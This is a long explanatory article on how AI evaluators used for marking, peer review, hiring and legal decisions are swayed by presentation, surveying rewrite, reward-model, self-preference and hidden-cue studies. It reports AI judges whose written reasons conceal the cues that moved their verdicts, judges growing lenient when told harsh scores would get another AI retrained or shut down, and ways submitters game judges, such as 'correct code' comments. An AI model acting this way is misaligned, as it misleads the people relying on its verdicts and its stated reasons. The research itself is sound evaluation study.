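# Should AI Systems Be Used as High-Stakes Evaluators When Polished Presentation Can Sway Them?

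## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to be swayed by presentation?

An AI evaluator is a language model that scores, ranks or reviews someone's work or case, or recommends a decision on it. A language model is a computer program that has learned to read and write from a very large body of text, so it can take in an essay, a research paper or a legal argument and return an opinion on it. Computer scientists call this use "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) explains its appeal by the limits of older automatic measures, which counted the runs of words that a text shared with a reference answer and so could not capture qualities such as factual accuracy or style. A language model can respond to both, but the style may also affect its opinion of everything else.

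The verdicts come in three main forms. The first is a score against a rubric (a list of criteria). A typical prompt, reproduced in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), tells the model to give a reply a single whole-number score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness combined, with no explanation. The second is a choice between two works. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), developers use these choices to collect preferences, while rubric-based grading and feedback to students need scores on an absolute scale. The third is a written review with a recommendation, as at academic conferences. Under the *2026 Reviewer Guide* for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers summarise a paper's claims, list its strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two key reasons, and then argue for that recommendation.

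Whether an AI evaluator scores answers or chooses between them affects how easily anyone can notice a problem. Scores show how far a verdict moved, while a choice shows only which answer won. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a pattern in which a model's choices between two answers look decisive even though its separate scores for them hardly differ.

Five uses of AI evaluators recur in the research. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports that university staff have begun to try language models for marking. In peer review, the largest deployment so far was at the AAAI-26 conference, whose organisers added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to King and Worthington (2026) in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic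 Hiring* (2025) examines employers' use of language models to screen and rank résumés, which applicants have often written with similar tools. In law, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite proposals to use models as assistants to judges and officials, and even to let them decide cases at first instance. AI developers also use language models to grade other AI systems, both to compare finished models and to provide feedback for training new ones, according to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026).

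### When the stakes are high

An evaluation is high-stakes when it largely decides a grade, a job, a publication, a legal right or something similarly important. The *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education defines a high-stakes test as one with "important, direct consequences" for the people or institutions involved.

Besides weight, it matters how hard the outcome is to reverse and whether the person judged can appeal to someone with the power to change it. Researchers whose paper a conference rejects can usually send it elsewhere a few months later, but a job applicant whom a model screens out in the first round may never learn why, and the vacancy is soon gone. Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets similar tests for adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. Its criteria include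 how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome and how far existing law provides effective redress.

The stakes therefore depend on how a model is used. When the same model reads the same essay, the stakes are low if the student wants comments on a draft and high if the mark the model gives counts towards the degree.

### Substance, presentation and the blurred line between them

Substance is what an evaluation is meant to measure, such as evidence, reasoning, skill or legal merit. Presentation is everything else about how the work appears, including its wording, length, confidence, layout, citations and framing. A content-preserving rewrite changes the presentation but not the substance. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced thousands of such rewrites from 120 papers submitted to ICLR. They varied six features, including how assertively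 a paper states its novelty, how much it emphasizes comparisons it already reports, and how elaborate its vocabulary and sentences are.

This distinction is harder to apply than to state, because clarity is itself a legitimate criterion. Under the *2026 Reviewer Instructions* of ICML, another machine-learning conference, reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Poor writing is also a ground for rejection if nobody can understand the key claims. Under the *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* of NeurIPS, a third such conference, a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, which is a scientific virtue. One review that ICLR prints as an example of good reviewing recommends rejection for four reasons, the last being that the paper is "imprecise and unpolished".

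An AI evaluator that gives a clearer paper a higher score for presentation is doing its job. It makes an error when better wording also raises the score for soundness, or another measure of merit, although the evidence has not changed. Much of the effect of wording seems to be on these merit scores. When Li, Wang and colleagues compared versions that played up a paper's novelty or evidence with versions that played them down, the AI reviewers' scores for contribution and soundness differed more than their scores for presentation.

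Separate marks at least make this fault visible, which a single overall score does not. If a rewrite raises a reply's score from 70 to 75 under the 0-to-100 prompt described earlier, nobody can tell from the score whether the evaluator gave more credit for clarity, which would be fair, or for accuracy, which would not.

Whether presentation should count also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Testing specialists use the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from something other than the quality a test is meant to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the testing theorist Samuel Messick called deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. An examiner might well treat this skill as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical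 power", the broader ability in the standards of the American mathematics teachers' council. An essay in a writing course is a more extreme case, because the marker is mostly assessing the prose.

Legal argument is harder still, because good advocates tend to combine stronger substance and finer prose in the same paragraph. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge has to be open to persuasion, because someone who has already decided cannot give a fair hearing. Yet the judge must not be so persuadable that cases depend on the skill of the advocates. The judge ought to respond if an advocate finds a precedent that her opponent missed, but not if she only makes the same point in finer prose.

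Even a careful rewrite can change a paper's content as well as its presentation. When "may improve accuracy" becomes "improves accuracy", one reader will see a change of tone and another will see a stronger claim, and a strict panel might well take marks off for it. Li, Wang and colleagues instructed their rewriting models to preserve the scientific meaning, and a program checked that citations, code and similar fixed elements had survived. They did not require each sentence to keep exactly the same meaning, so their results depend partly on the models having followed the instruction.

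### A formal statement

Write V(x) for the merit that a careful expert panel would find in a work x, and f(x) for the score that the AI evaluator gives it. Let x′ be a rewrite of x. The evaluator is presentation-sensitive if

V(x′) ≈ V(x), but f(x′) clearly differs from f(x).

In words, the panel would call the two versions about equally good, and the AI scores them differently.

V is an idealisation, because real experts disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite research on UK psychology degrees in which two people marked the same work. Depending on the compulsory unit, their marks had a correlation as low as 0.47 or as high as 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell in perfect step. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose appeal cases on which the judges had split, so that there was no uncontroversial right answer. The definition can still be applied despite such disagreement,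 because it only requires V to be about the same for both versions, and we can judge that without knowing the value of V(x). A researcher may be unsure whether a paper deserves a 5 or a 7 and still be confident that swapping plain words for fancy ones didn't improve it. Li, Wang and colleagues use this logic when they compare each rewrite with the original paper, under the same AI reviewer and instructions.

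The words "clearly differs" need a yardstick too, because a language model can give the same text different scores on different occasions. Presentation sensitivity is how far the score moves beyond that ordinary random variation. The way to measure it is to have the evaluator read each version many times and compare the averages:

presentation effect = average of f(x′) − average of f(x)

Suppose the scores for an unchanged text have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A gap of 0.3 between single readings of each version is then weak evidence of a real difference. With 50 readings of each version, the standard error of the difference between the average scores falls to 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1. A gap of 0.3 between the averages is three times the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

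Being swayed by presentation is different from two related faults. The first is inaccuracy. A program that gave every work a 5 would not be swayed by presentation, but it would be useless. The second is sensitivity to things outside the work. Li, Dou and colleagues left the text under evaluation unchanged and altered the scoring prompt, for instance by reordering the rubric or replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters, and found that this also disturbed the scores. This is a real defect, but the person who submitted the work has no control over it.

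### How a small effect changes a decision

Suppose two research proposals compete for one funding place. A careful panel would give proposal A 6.2 out of 10 and proposal B 6.0, and the AI evaluator would give the same scores if both teams wrote in the same plain style. But team B uses a rewriting tool that makes its claims sound more confident and moves its existing results to the front, which raises its score to 6.3.

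| Proposal | Merit, V | Presentation effect | AI score, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| B | 6.0 | +0.3 | 6.3 |

B gets the place, although A is the better proposal. An effect of 0.3 is plausible, since Li, Wang and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.29 when their rewriters emphasized a paper's existing evidence more.

The order reverses when B's presentation effect exceeds A's by more than the gap in merit. Here the effects differ by 0.3 and the merits by 0.2. If team A used the same tool and also gained 0.3, the scores would be 6.5 and 6.3, and A would win again. The contest would still be unfair, because a third team that wrote its own plain text for a proposal of merit 6.4 would lose to A.

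Away from the cut-off, the score that separates success from failure, the same 0.3 changes nothing. A proposal of merit 4.0 rises to 4.3 and still fails. A proposal of merit 8.0 would have won the place without any polish. With a fixed pass mark of 6, an effect of +0.3 matters only for works whose merit lies between 5.7 and 6.0. If 40 works out of 1,000 fall in that band and all of them gain from the effect, 40 outcomes change and 960 stay as they were. So the average size of a presentation effect is a poor guide to the harm it does. One also has to know how many works crowd around the cut-off, and a funder choosing among many near-equal applications may find that a good share of them do. (The example gives every work the same 0.3 for simplicity. Real effects vary with the paper, the rewriter and the AI reviewer.)

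### Why a strategic submitter is different from random error

One could object that every evaluator makes errors of 0.3, human panels included, and that nobody abolishes exams or grant competitions over them. The objection would hold if presentation effects behaved like random error. In classical test theory, NCME explains, a person's observed score is a true score plus an independent random error. For an AI evaluator that is otherwise accurate, presentation adds one more term:

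f(x) = V(x) + p(x) + e

Here e is the random error, which averages out to zero, and p(x) is the contribution of the presentation. Random error can lose A the place this year and win it back next year, and neither team can turn it to its own advantage. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the typical size of the random error to a third, but it doesn't reduce p(x), because every reading is of the same polished text.

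The submitter also chooses p(x). Economists and computer scientists study this situation as "strategic classification", which *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) credits to work by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. People who know something about a decision rule spend effort or money to change the features it depends on. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) uses the word "gaming" for candidates who change how they represent themselves to get a better result, and *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a cosmetically edited résumé. In the classical version of the theory, the person's true qualification stays fixed while the visible features change. A content-preserving rewrite fits that description because it raises f and leaves V unchanged.

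A submitter with this aim can try to raise p(x) by producing ten versions, scoring each with the same model or a similar one, and sending in the best. Students already do part of this. Corsi and colleagues report that they routinely ask language models to estimate the quality of their essays. Some of the best version's lead will be luck and will disappear when the official evaluator scores the text afresh, but any lead from presentation that the official evaluator also rewards will remain.

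Some strategic actions raise the underlying quality as well as the score, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* deals with such cases. A researcher who untangles a muddled proof to please a reviewer, and finds a mistake while doing so, has raised V along with f. Whether people improve the work or only rewrite it will depend a good deal on cost, and rewriting is now very cheap. Li, Wang and colleagues spent about $29,000 on model calls for 4,080 rewritten papers and more than 42,000 AI reviews, or roughly $7 per rewritten paper with the reviews included. A new experiment usually costs far more, and it may not come out the way the applicant hoped.

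## Why do language models respond to presentation?

Researchers have proposed five explanations for why AI evaluators give extra marks for length or a confident tone without being told to. More than one may apply to a single verdict, but some rest on much better evidence than others.

### Human preferences in the training data

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to produce replies that people like. They ask people to choose the better of two replies, many thousands of times, and fit a second model, called a reward model, to those choices. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and the fit assumes that

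P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred, and if one reply's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. The data don't include the reasons for each choice. If the better replies also happened to be longer, a reward model that adds a little for length will fit the data well, and the language model then learns from those inflated rewards.

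Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced this chain from the data to the models' judgments. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions, had a language model write one reply with more of the feature and one with less, and asked three people to choose between the two. Four reward models and three general-purpose models then chose between the same pairs. Overall, the models favoured the reply with more of the feature over 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

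The researchers then looked at 2,500 examples from the four reward models' training data. When only one of two replies used a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. So the reward model favoured features that people mildly disliked when they saw them in isolation, except for lists, which people also liked.

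Correlations like these could have other causes, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained the reward models further on examples in which the reply with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. The average gap between the models' and people's preference for the features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' disagreement with people fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and rose slightly for lists and flattery.

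The length skew in the raw data can be very small. In the human choices that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference training greatly amplified a similarly slight skew. Some models are instead biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers to school mathematics problems in short and padded versions. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised padding, and so preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one more often than they should.

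All five reward models scored confident answers higher than hedged ones. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a flatly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer, although the hedged one is more honest.

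The evidence on citations is weaker. People do seem to reward citations just for being there. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's choices between AI answers that cite web sources, claims with irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as claims with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). AI evaluators in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also favoured answers with more diverse citations, by 5 to 8 percentage points, a somewhat stronger preference than people showed. But the content of the answers predicted the AI choices much better than the human ones. The AI evaluators could not look up the sources, so they could judge a citation only by its text.

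### Familiar text and self-preference

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and so it can measure how predictable a whole text is. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words) )

If a model gives every word of a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10, and lower values mean the text is more familiar to the model. The familiarity hypothesis is that evaluators give familiar text higher marks. A model assigns high probability to text it wrote, so the hypothesis predicts self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text by similar models, above equally good text by others. Self-preference matters for anyone who polishes work with the tool that will later score it, as many job applicants may now do.

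Self-preference is hard to distinguish from a correct belief that one's own work is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) addressed this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a test that code must pass. They counted how often an evaluator wrongly marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for the evaluator's own output by the average rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 evaluators had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. On the coding tasks, most ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. On a set of medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did.

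Question difficulty may explain at least part of results like the ratio of 20. A model tends to answer hard questions wrongly and also to judge answers to them poorly, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell the answers apart. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the evaluator's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any preference that remains after the swap can't be a preference for the evaluator's own answer. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time, but that was only 6.8 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings they reproduced lost statistical significance. Pombal and colleagues report that their effect persists when they control for difficulty, so self-preference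 probably exists, but many published figures for it are too high.

It is unclear how much of the remainder comes from familiarity. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, an evaluator compared answers in different languages, and its preferences correlated only weakly to moderately with perplexity (−0.3 to −0.4). At equal perplexity, it was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of around 0.1 between rewards and how typical a text was of a particular model's style. That accounts for about 1% of the variation, although the share reached 16% for some pairs of models.

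*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) directly challenges the familiarity explanation. On one measure, evaluators gave their own work 5.16 when the label named them as the author and 4.60 when it named another model. They gave another model's work 5.09 and 4.52 under the same two labels. Changing the label moved the score by more than half a point, while changing the true author moved it by less than a tenth of a point. Familiarity can't explain the label's effect, because the text stayed the same when the label changed.

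### One impression for several criteria

Psychologists call it the "halo effect" when a rater's overall impression of a person influences their ratings of separate traits. AI evaluators may show a similar effect when they judge answers on the separate criteria of a rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied four evaluators on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The evaluators compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with an instruction not to mix the criteria, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so ranking the answers by style would have produced almost the same order as ranking them by correctness.

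Some of that agreement could be genuine, because a stronger model's answers are often both more correct and better written. Feuer and colleagues did not vary the presentation alone, so their result doesn't show that style affected the correctness score. The peer-review rewrites by Li, Wang and colleagues are more relevant, because changing the wording changed the scores for soundness and contribution. Scoring the criteria one at a time did not remove the problem, because the scores changed a good deal but the order of the models stayed the same.

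A second result from the same benchmark fits less neatly. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each overall verdict from the five separate scores,

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

and measured the share of the variation left in the error term. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and around 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. If a single impression drove every score, the overall verdict should have followed the others closely. So the criteria were neither independent of one another nor a good account of the final decision, which reduces the value of separate marks as a way of spotting undeserved credit.

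### Cues that the explanation leaves out

Many AI evaluators give reasons for their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading those reasons is a reliable way to check the verdicts. The researchers took 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short creative pieces, and gave each text a one-sentence label with an invented claim, for example that its author was an expert or that it dated from 1950. Six models chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason, then did so again with the labels swapped. The researchers recorded how far the choices shifted and how often the reasons mentioned the label.

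| Model and label | Texts | Shift in choices (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, new or old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, new or old | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, new or old | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, Black or white author | Factual | −3 | 46% |

A date can be a fair reason to distrust a factual answer but is hardly a reason to dislike a story. Yet the shifts averaged about 18 points on the factual texts and 23 on the creative ones, while mentions of the label fell from 10% to 2%. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), an earlier version of the experiment, found similar results with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

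Anyone who audits an AI evaluator by reading its reasons can therefore miss cues that affect its choices or suspect cues that barely do. Claude 3 Haiku's reasons never mention the dates that influenced its choices. Qwen3's often mention the author's ethnicity, which had almost no effect on the outcome. To learn whether a cue matters, an auditor has to change it and run the evaluation again. Marioriyad and colleagues asked only for a short reason, which can't list every influence, so an omission is limited evidence about the model. The problem for auditors remains, because they usually have only such a short reason to go on.

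### File names and stated consequences

The labels in that experiment were part of the prompt, but weaker hints can also move a score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four of his own texts, including an extract from a planned popular book and an overview of junior chess in Wales, and changed only the file name. The name was either neutral or marked the text as "from Sergey", "from Chen", or "from" one of three AI systems. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored every combination of text and file name 152 times from 0 to 10, which gave 10,944 scores for about $36.

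On average the effect was small. Compared with a neutral or "Sergey" name, an AI system's name lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, and raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12. Scores for individual texts varied much more. Claude's average score for the book extract varied by 0.85 points depending on the file name, almost half the gap between its averages for the best and worst of the four texts. The direction of the effect also differed between texts. Claude gave the book extract and the chess overview lower scores when they bore its own name rather than a rival's, but gave an exam answer a higher one.

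Submitters choose their file names, so they could optimise them even though the names are not part of the work. This would be hard to do reliably, though. Popov included the file name as text in the prompt, and when he repeated one comparison by uploading the file instead, a bonus of 0.7 points became a penalty of 0.3.

By contrast, whoever runs an evaluation chooses what to tell the model about the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 1,520 AI replies as safe or unsafe. In some runs they added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the AI that wrote the replies, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest effect in the main comparison was that DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 23.3% of borderline replies unsafe when told about release,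 down from 33.1% without the sentence, even though the prospect of release ought to make an evaluator stricter. Gupta and colleagues put the average effect at about 3 points, but their detailed results show most of it on one of two safety datasets. On the other, many shifts were close to zero or went the other way.

They also searched 4,560 of DeepSeek's chains of reasoning for any reference to the consequences and found none. These were long working notes, which partly answers the objection about short reasons. However, the search relied on keywords, including ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence". A count of zero across thousands of discussions of harmful material is therefore surprising, and it would be good to have people read a sample.

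### Plausibility rather than rhetoric

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a weakness for persuasive language does not explain all this. The researchers studied 14 models that take in images as well as text. Each model was given a picture (such as a medical scan or a chart), a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers varied only the explanation attached to the answer.

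On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, 29.7% of those with a plain justification, and 28.6% of those with a step-by-step rationale. Arguments written with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats, were no more effective than the plain justification, as the models still rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers. Three models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the fall in rejections. In one version of the test, threats, which were rated most rhetorical, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, compared with 14.4 points for the technique rated least rhetorical, which simply packs in information.

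The models also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with a plain justification against 23.3% without. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard way to separate a judge's ability from a judge's willingness to say yes. Let z convert a rate into its position on a normal curve. Then

ability: d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

strictness: c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

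Putting the average rates into these formulas gives an ability of about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanation barely changed the models' ability to tell right from wrong, but it made them more likely to accept both.

The explanations apparently swayed the models because they gave specific support for the answer being judged. Generic filler made the models slightly stricter, and an explanation that belonged to another question made them much stricter. Specific support is closer to substance than a confident tone is, so it's reasonable for an evaluator to give it some weight, but it's a mistake to do so when the picture contradicts it. The models made this mistake even on easy questions. They could answer 93% of these correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84%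 to 77%.

Code evaluators show a similar pattern. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected correct and incorrect solutions to 200 programming problems in each of five languages and altered them without changing what the programs do. Adding the comment "correct code" to Java programs raised the share of correct solutions Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 62% to 79%, and lowered the share of faulty ones it caught from 85% to 66%. A comment implying that an expert wrote the code made almost no difference. Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect, lowering the share of correct Java solutions GPT-4o accepted from 87% to 60%. A human reviewer might well object to such comments too, but the task was only to judge whether the code worked.

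One result from Moon and colleagues doesn't fit the idea of specific support. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters made the code harder to read, but Claude caught 67% of faulty C++ programs instead of 79%. They suggest that odd names may pass for sophistication, but they did not test this.

### Are the effects smaller in models of late 2026?

Newer models are probably less swayed by presentation on average, though no study here ran the same test on several generations of models. Popov contrasts his shifts of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale with shifts of roughly 1.2 points in a 2025 experiment on author labels. That experiment used other texts and a more prominent label, so newer models may not explain the whole difference. Cai and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers eight open models rejected fell by about 20 percentage points when the answers came with an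 explanation. The share fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was still swayed on a separate set of pictures.

Self-preference has not faded in the same way. Popov ran a second experiment on 90 texts written by the three AI systems. Under a neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its general severity and the quality of the texts would predict, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. The experiments on hidden cues, rubrics and code all used models that are now more than a year old, so their numbers are a poor guide to the size of those effects today.

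### What is known about causes and what is inferred

Nearly all of these experiments change one thing and watch the verdict. That is enough to establish that a label or a comment caused a score to move, but it says little about why the model responds to it. For two features there is evidence from inside the model. A reward model represents each text as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and so obtained a direction p that stands for length. They then removed that direction from the list h for every new text:

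h_new = h − (p · h) p

In the older reward model, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same operation on a direction for hedging reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models. It failed for flattery because the models also agreed less with users who were right.

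Together with the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, this makes a good case that reward models learn from their data to favor certain features, and store some of that preference in a simple form. But essays are marked by language models trained with reward models, and Fein and colleagues did not examine how much of the bias passes from one to the other. Outsiders can't repeat the operation on commercial models because those models' internal numbers are secret. The claim that commercial evaluators acquired their habits this way is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

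The other explanations have less evidence behind them. Weak correlations support familiarity, but the label experiment counts against it. The halo effect describes scores that move together, which would also happen if good answers were simply good in several ways. To explain the leniency towards AI systems that face retraining or shutdown, Gupta and colleagues suggest that preference training may have left models inclined to avoid conflict, but they call this speculation.

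## How much does rewriting a research paper change its AI review?

When a language model rewrites a research paper without adding new research, the paper's AI review score typically changes by a few tenths of a point on a ten-point scale. The amount depends on which features of the writing change, which model rewrites the paper and which model reviews it. The August 2026 experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues varied all three.

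The 120 papers came from ICLR 2026, with 20 from each of six bands of average human rating, so the sample ran from clear rejections to some of the best submissions. The researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote every paper in full, changing one feature of the writing at a time. Five models reviewed the originals and the rewrites without being told which was which: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

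### Playing each feature up and down

For each of six features, the rewriters made one version that played it up and another that played it down. Both are necessary because a language model that rewrites a whole paper changes more than its target. It may also tidy the grammar, for instance, and leave behind its own habits of phrasing, which could raise or lower the score by themselves. Let r be the effect of these side changes, and let u and d be the effects of playing the feature up and down. Then

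change in score when played up = r + u

change in score when played down = r + d

gap between the two versions = u − d

The side changes cancel out in the gap between the two versions, provided they affect both about equally. The results in the table are averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and two sets of reviewing instructions.

| Feature | Played up | Played down | Change when played up | Change when played down | Gap |
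|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on reported comparisons | Less emphasis on them | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | More assertive claims | More cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | Broader framing | Framing limited to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contribution structure | Explicit signposts | Contributions folded into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
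| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Contribution structure affected scores less than claims of novelty did. The gap in scores between opposite rewrites was only 0.14 for contribution structure, against 0.54 for novelty. Signposting the contributions raised scores by 0.19, as much as bolder claims of novelty did, but folding the contributions into the narrative also raised scores slightly. An experiment that tested only signposting and bolder claims would have made the two features look equally important.

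The AI reviewers responded mainly to how a paper described the strength of its evidence, the novelty of its idea and how widely the idea applies. For each of these three features, the version that played it up did better than the version that played it down for more than 100 of the 120 papers. Sophisticated vocabulary and complicated sentences made no difference. Changes in the overall score had rank correlations of up to 0.80 with changes in the contribution score, but rarely above 0.2 with changes in the presentation score.

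For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores about twice as much as bold wording raised them. This may be because most submissions already claim as much as they reasonably can, which leaves more room to weaken claims than to strengthen them. A careful author who says only that a method worked on the three datasets tested is at a disadvantage. Fein and colleagues similarly found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores even when the answers are correct.

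Li, Wang and colleagues counted how often a review gave a rating of 6 or more, the accepting side of the scale, to see how such gaps could affect decisions. Papers with their evidence played up got such a rating 13 percentage points more often than the same papers with it played down. The difference was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. These ratings come from single AI reviews, while conference decisions also depend on other reviewers and the chairs.

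### Low scores rose and high scores fell

The effect of a rewrite also seemed to depend heavily on the paper's first AI score. Under the standard instructions, playing up the evidence raised scores by an average of 1.05 points for papers that an AI reviewer had first scored 1 to 3, but lowered them by 0.19 for papers first scored 8 to 10. Much of this pattern is probably regression to the mean rather than an effect of the rewriting.

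An AI review score is partly luck. Papers with very low scores have had more than their share of bad luck, and on a second reading their luck will on average be ordinary. If m is the average score, s is a paper's first score and k is the share of the differences between papers that carries over to a second review, then

expected second score = m + k × (s − m)

With an average of 6.3 and a k of 0.8, an unchanged paper that first scored 3 would get about 3.7 the second time, and one that first scored 9 would get about 8.5. The ends of the scale add to this effect, because a paper that scored 10 can only stay there or fall.

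The pattern disappears when the papers are sorted by human scores instead of AI scores, as it should if it comes from luck in the first AI score. For versions with all six features played up together, the average change was +1.42 for papers with the lowest AI scores and −0.88 for those with the highest. When Li, Wang and colleagues sorted the same papers by their human scores, the average changes were all between +0.10 and +0.28.

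Papers that GPT-5.5 had first scored 1 to 3 gained 0.67 points when the rewriters played up the evidence and 0.58 when they played it down, so most of the gain did not depend on the direction of the rewriting. Papers that GPT-5 mini had first scored 8 to 10 lost points in both cases, 0.58 when the rewriters played up the evidence and 1.44 when they played it down.

The numbers may also have another explanation: some originals may have contained wording that happened to lower a particular reviewer's score, and any thorough rewrite would have removed it. That would be a real effect of presentation, not luck. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to have the unchanged originals reviewed again and measure how much their scores change. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated reviews only in a side check, and most of their figures rest on one review per version. They acknowledge that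 regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern.

This problem doesn't affect the gaps in the table, because the two versions of a paper share the same original and the same first score. But an individual author can't easily predict the outcome of a rewrite. Some papers that first scored 4 or 5 reached the threshold of 6, and some that first scored 6 or 7 fell below it.

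### One reviewer marked most rewrites down

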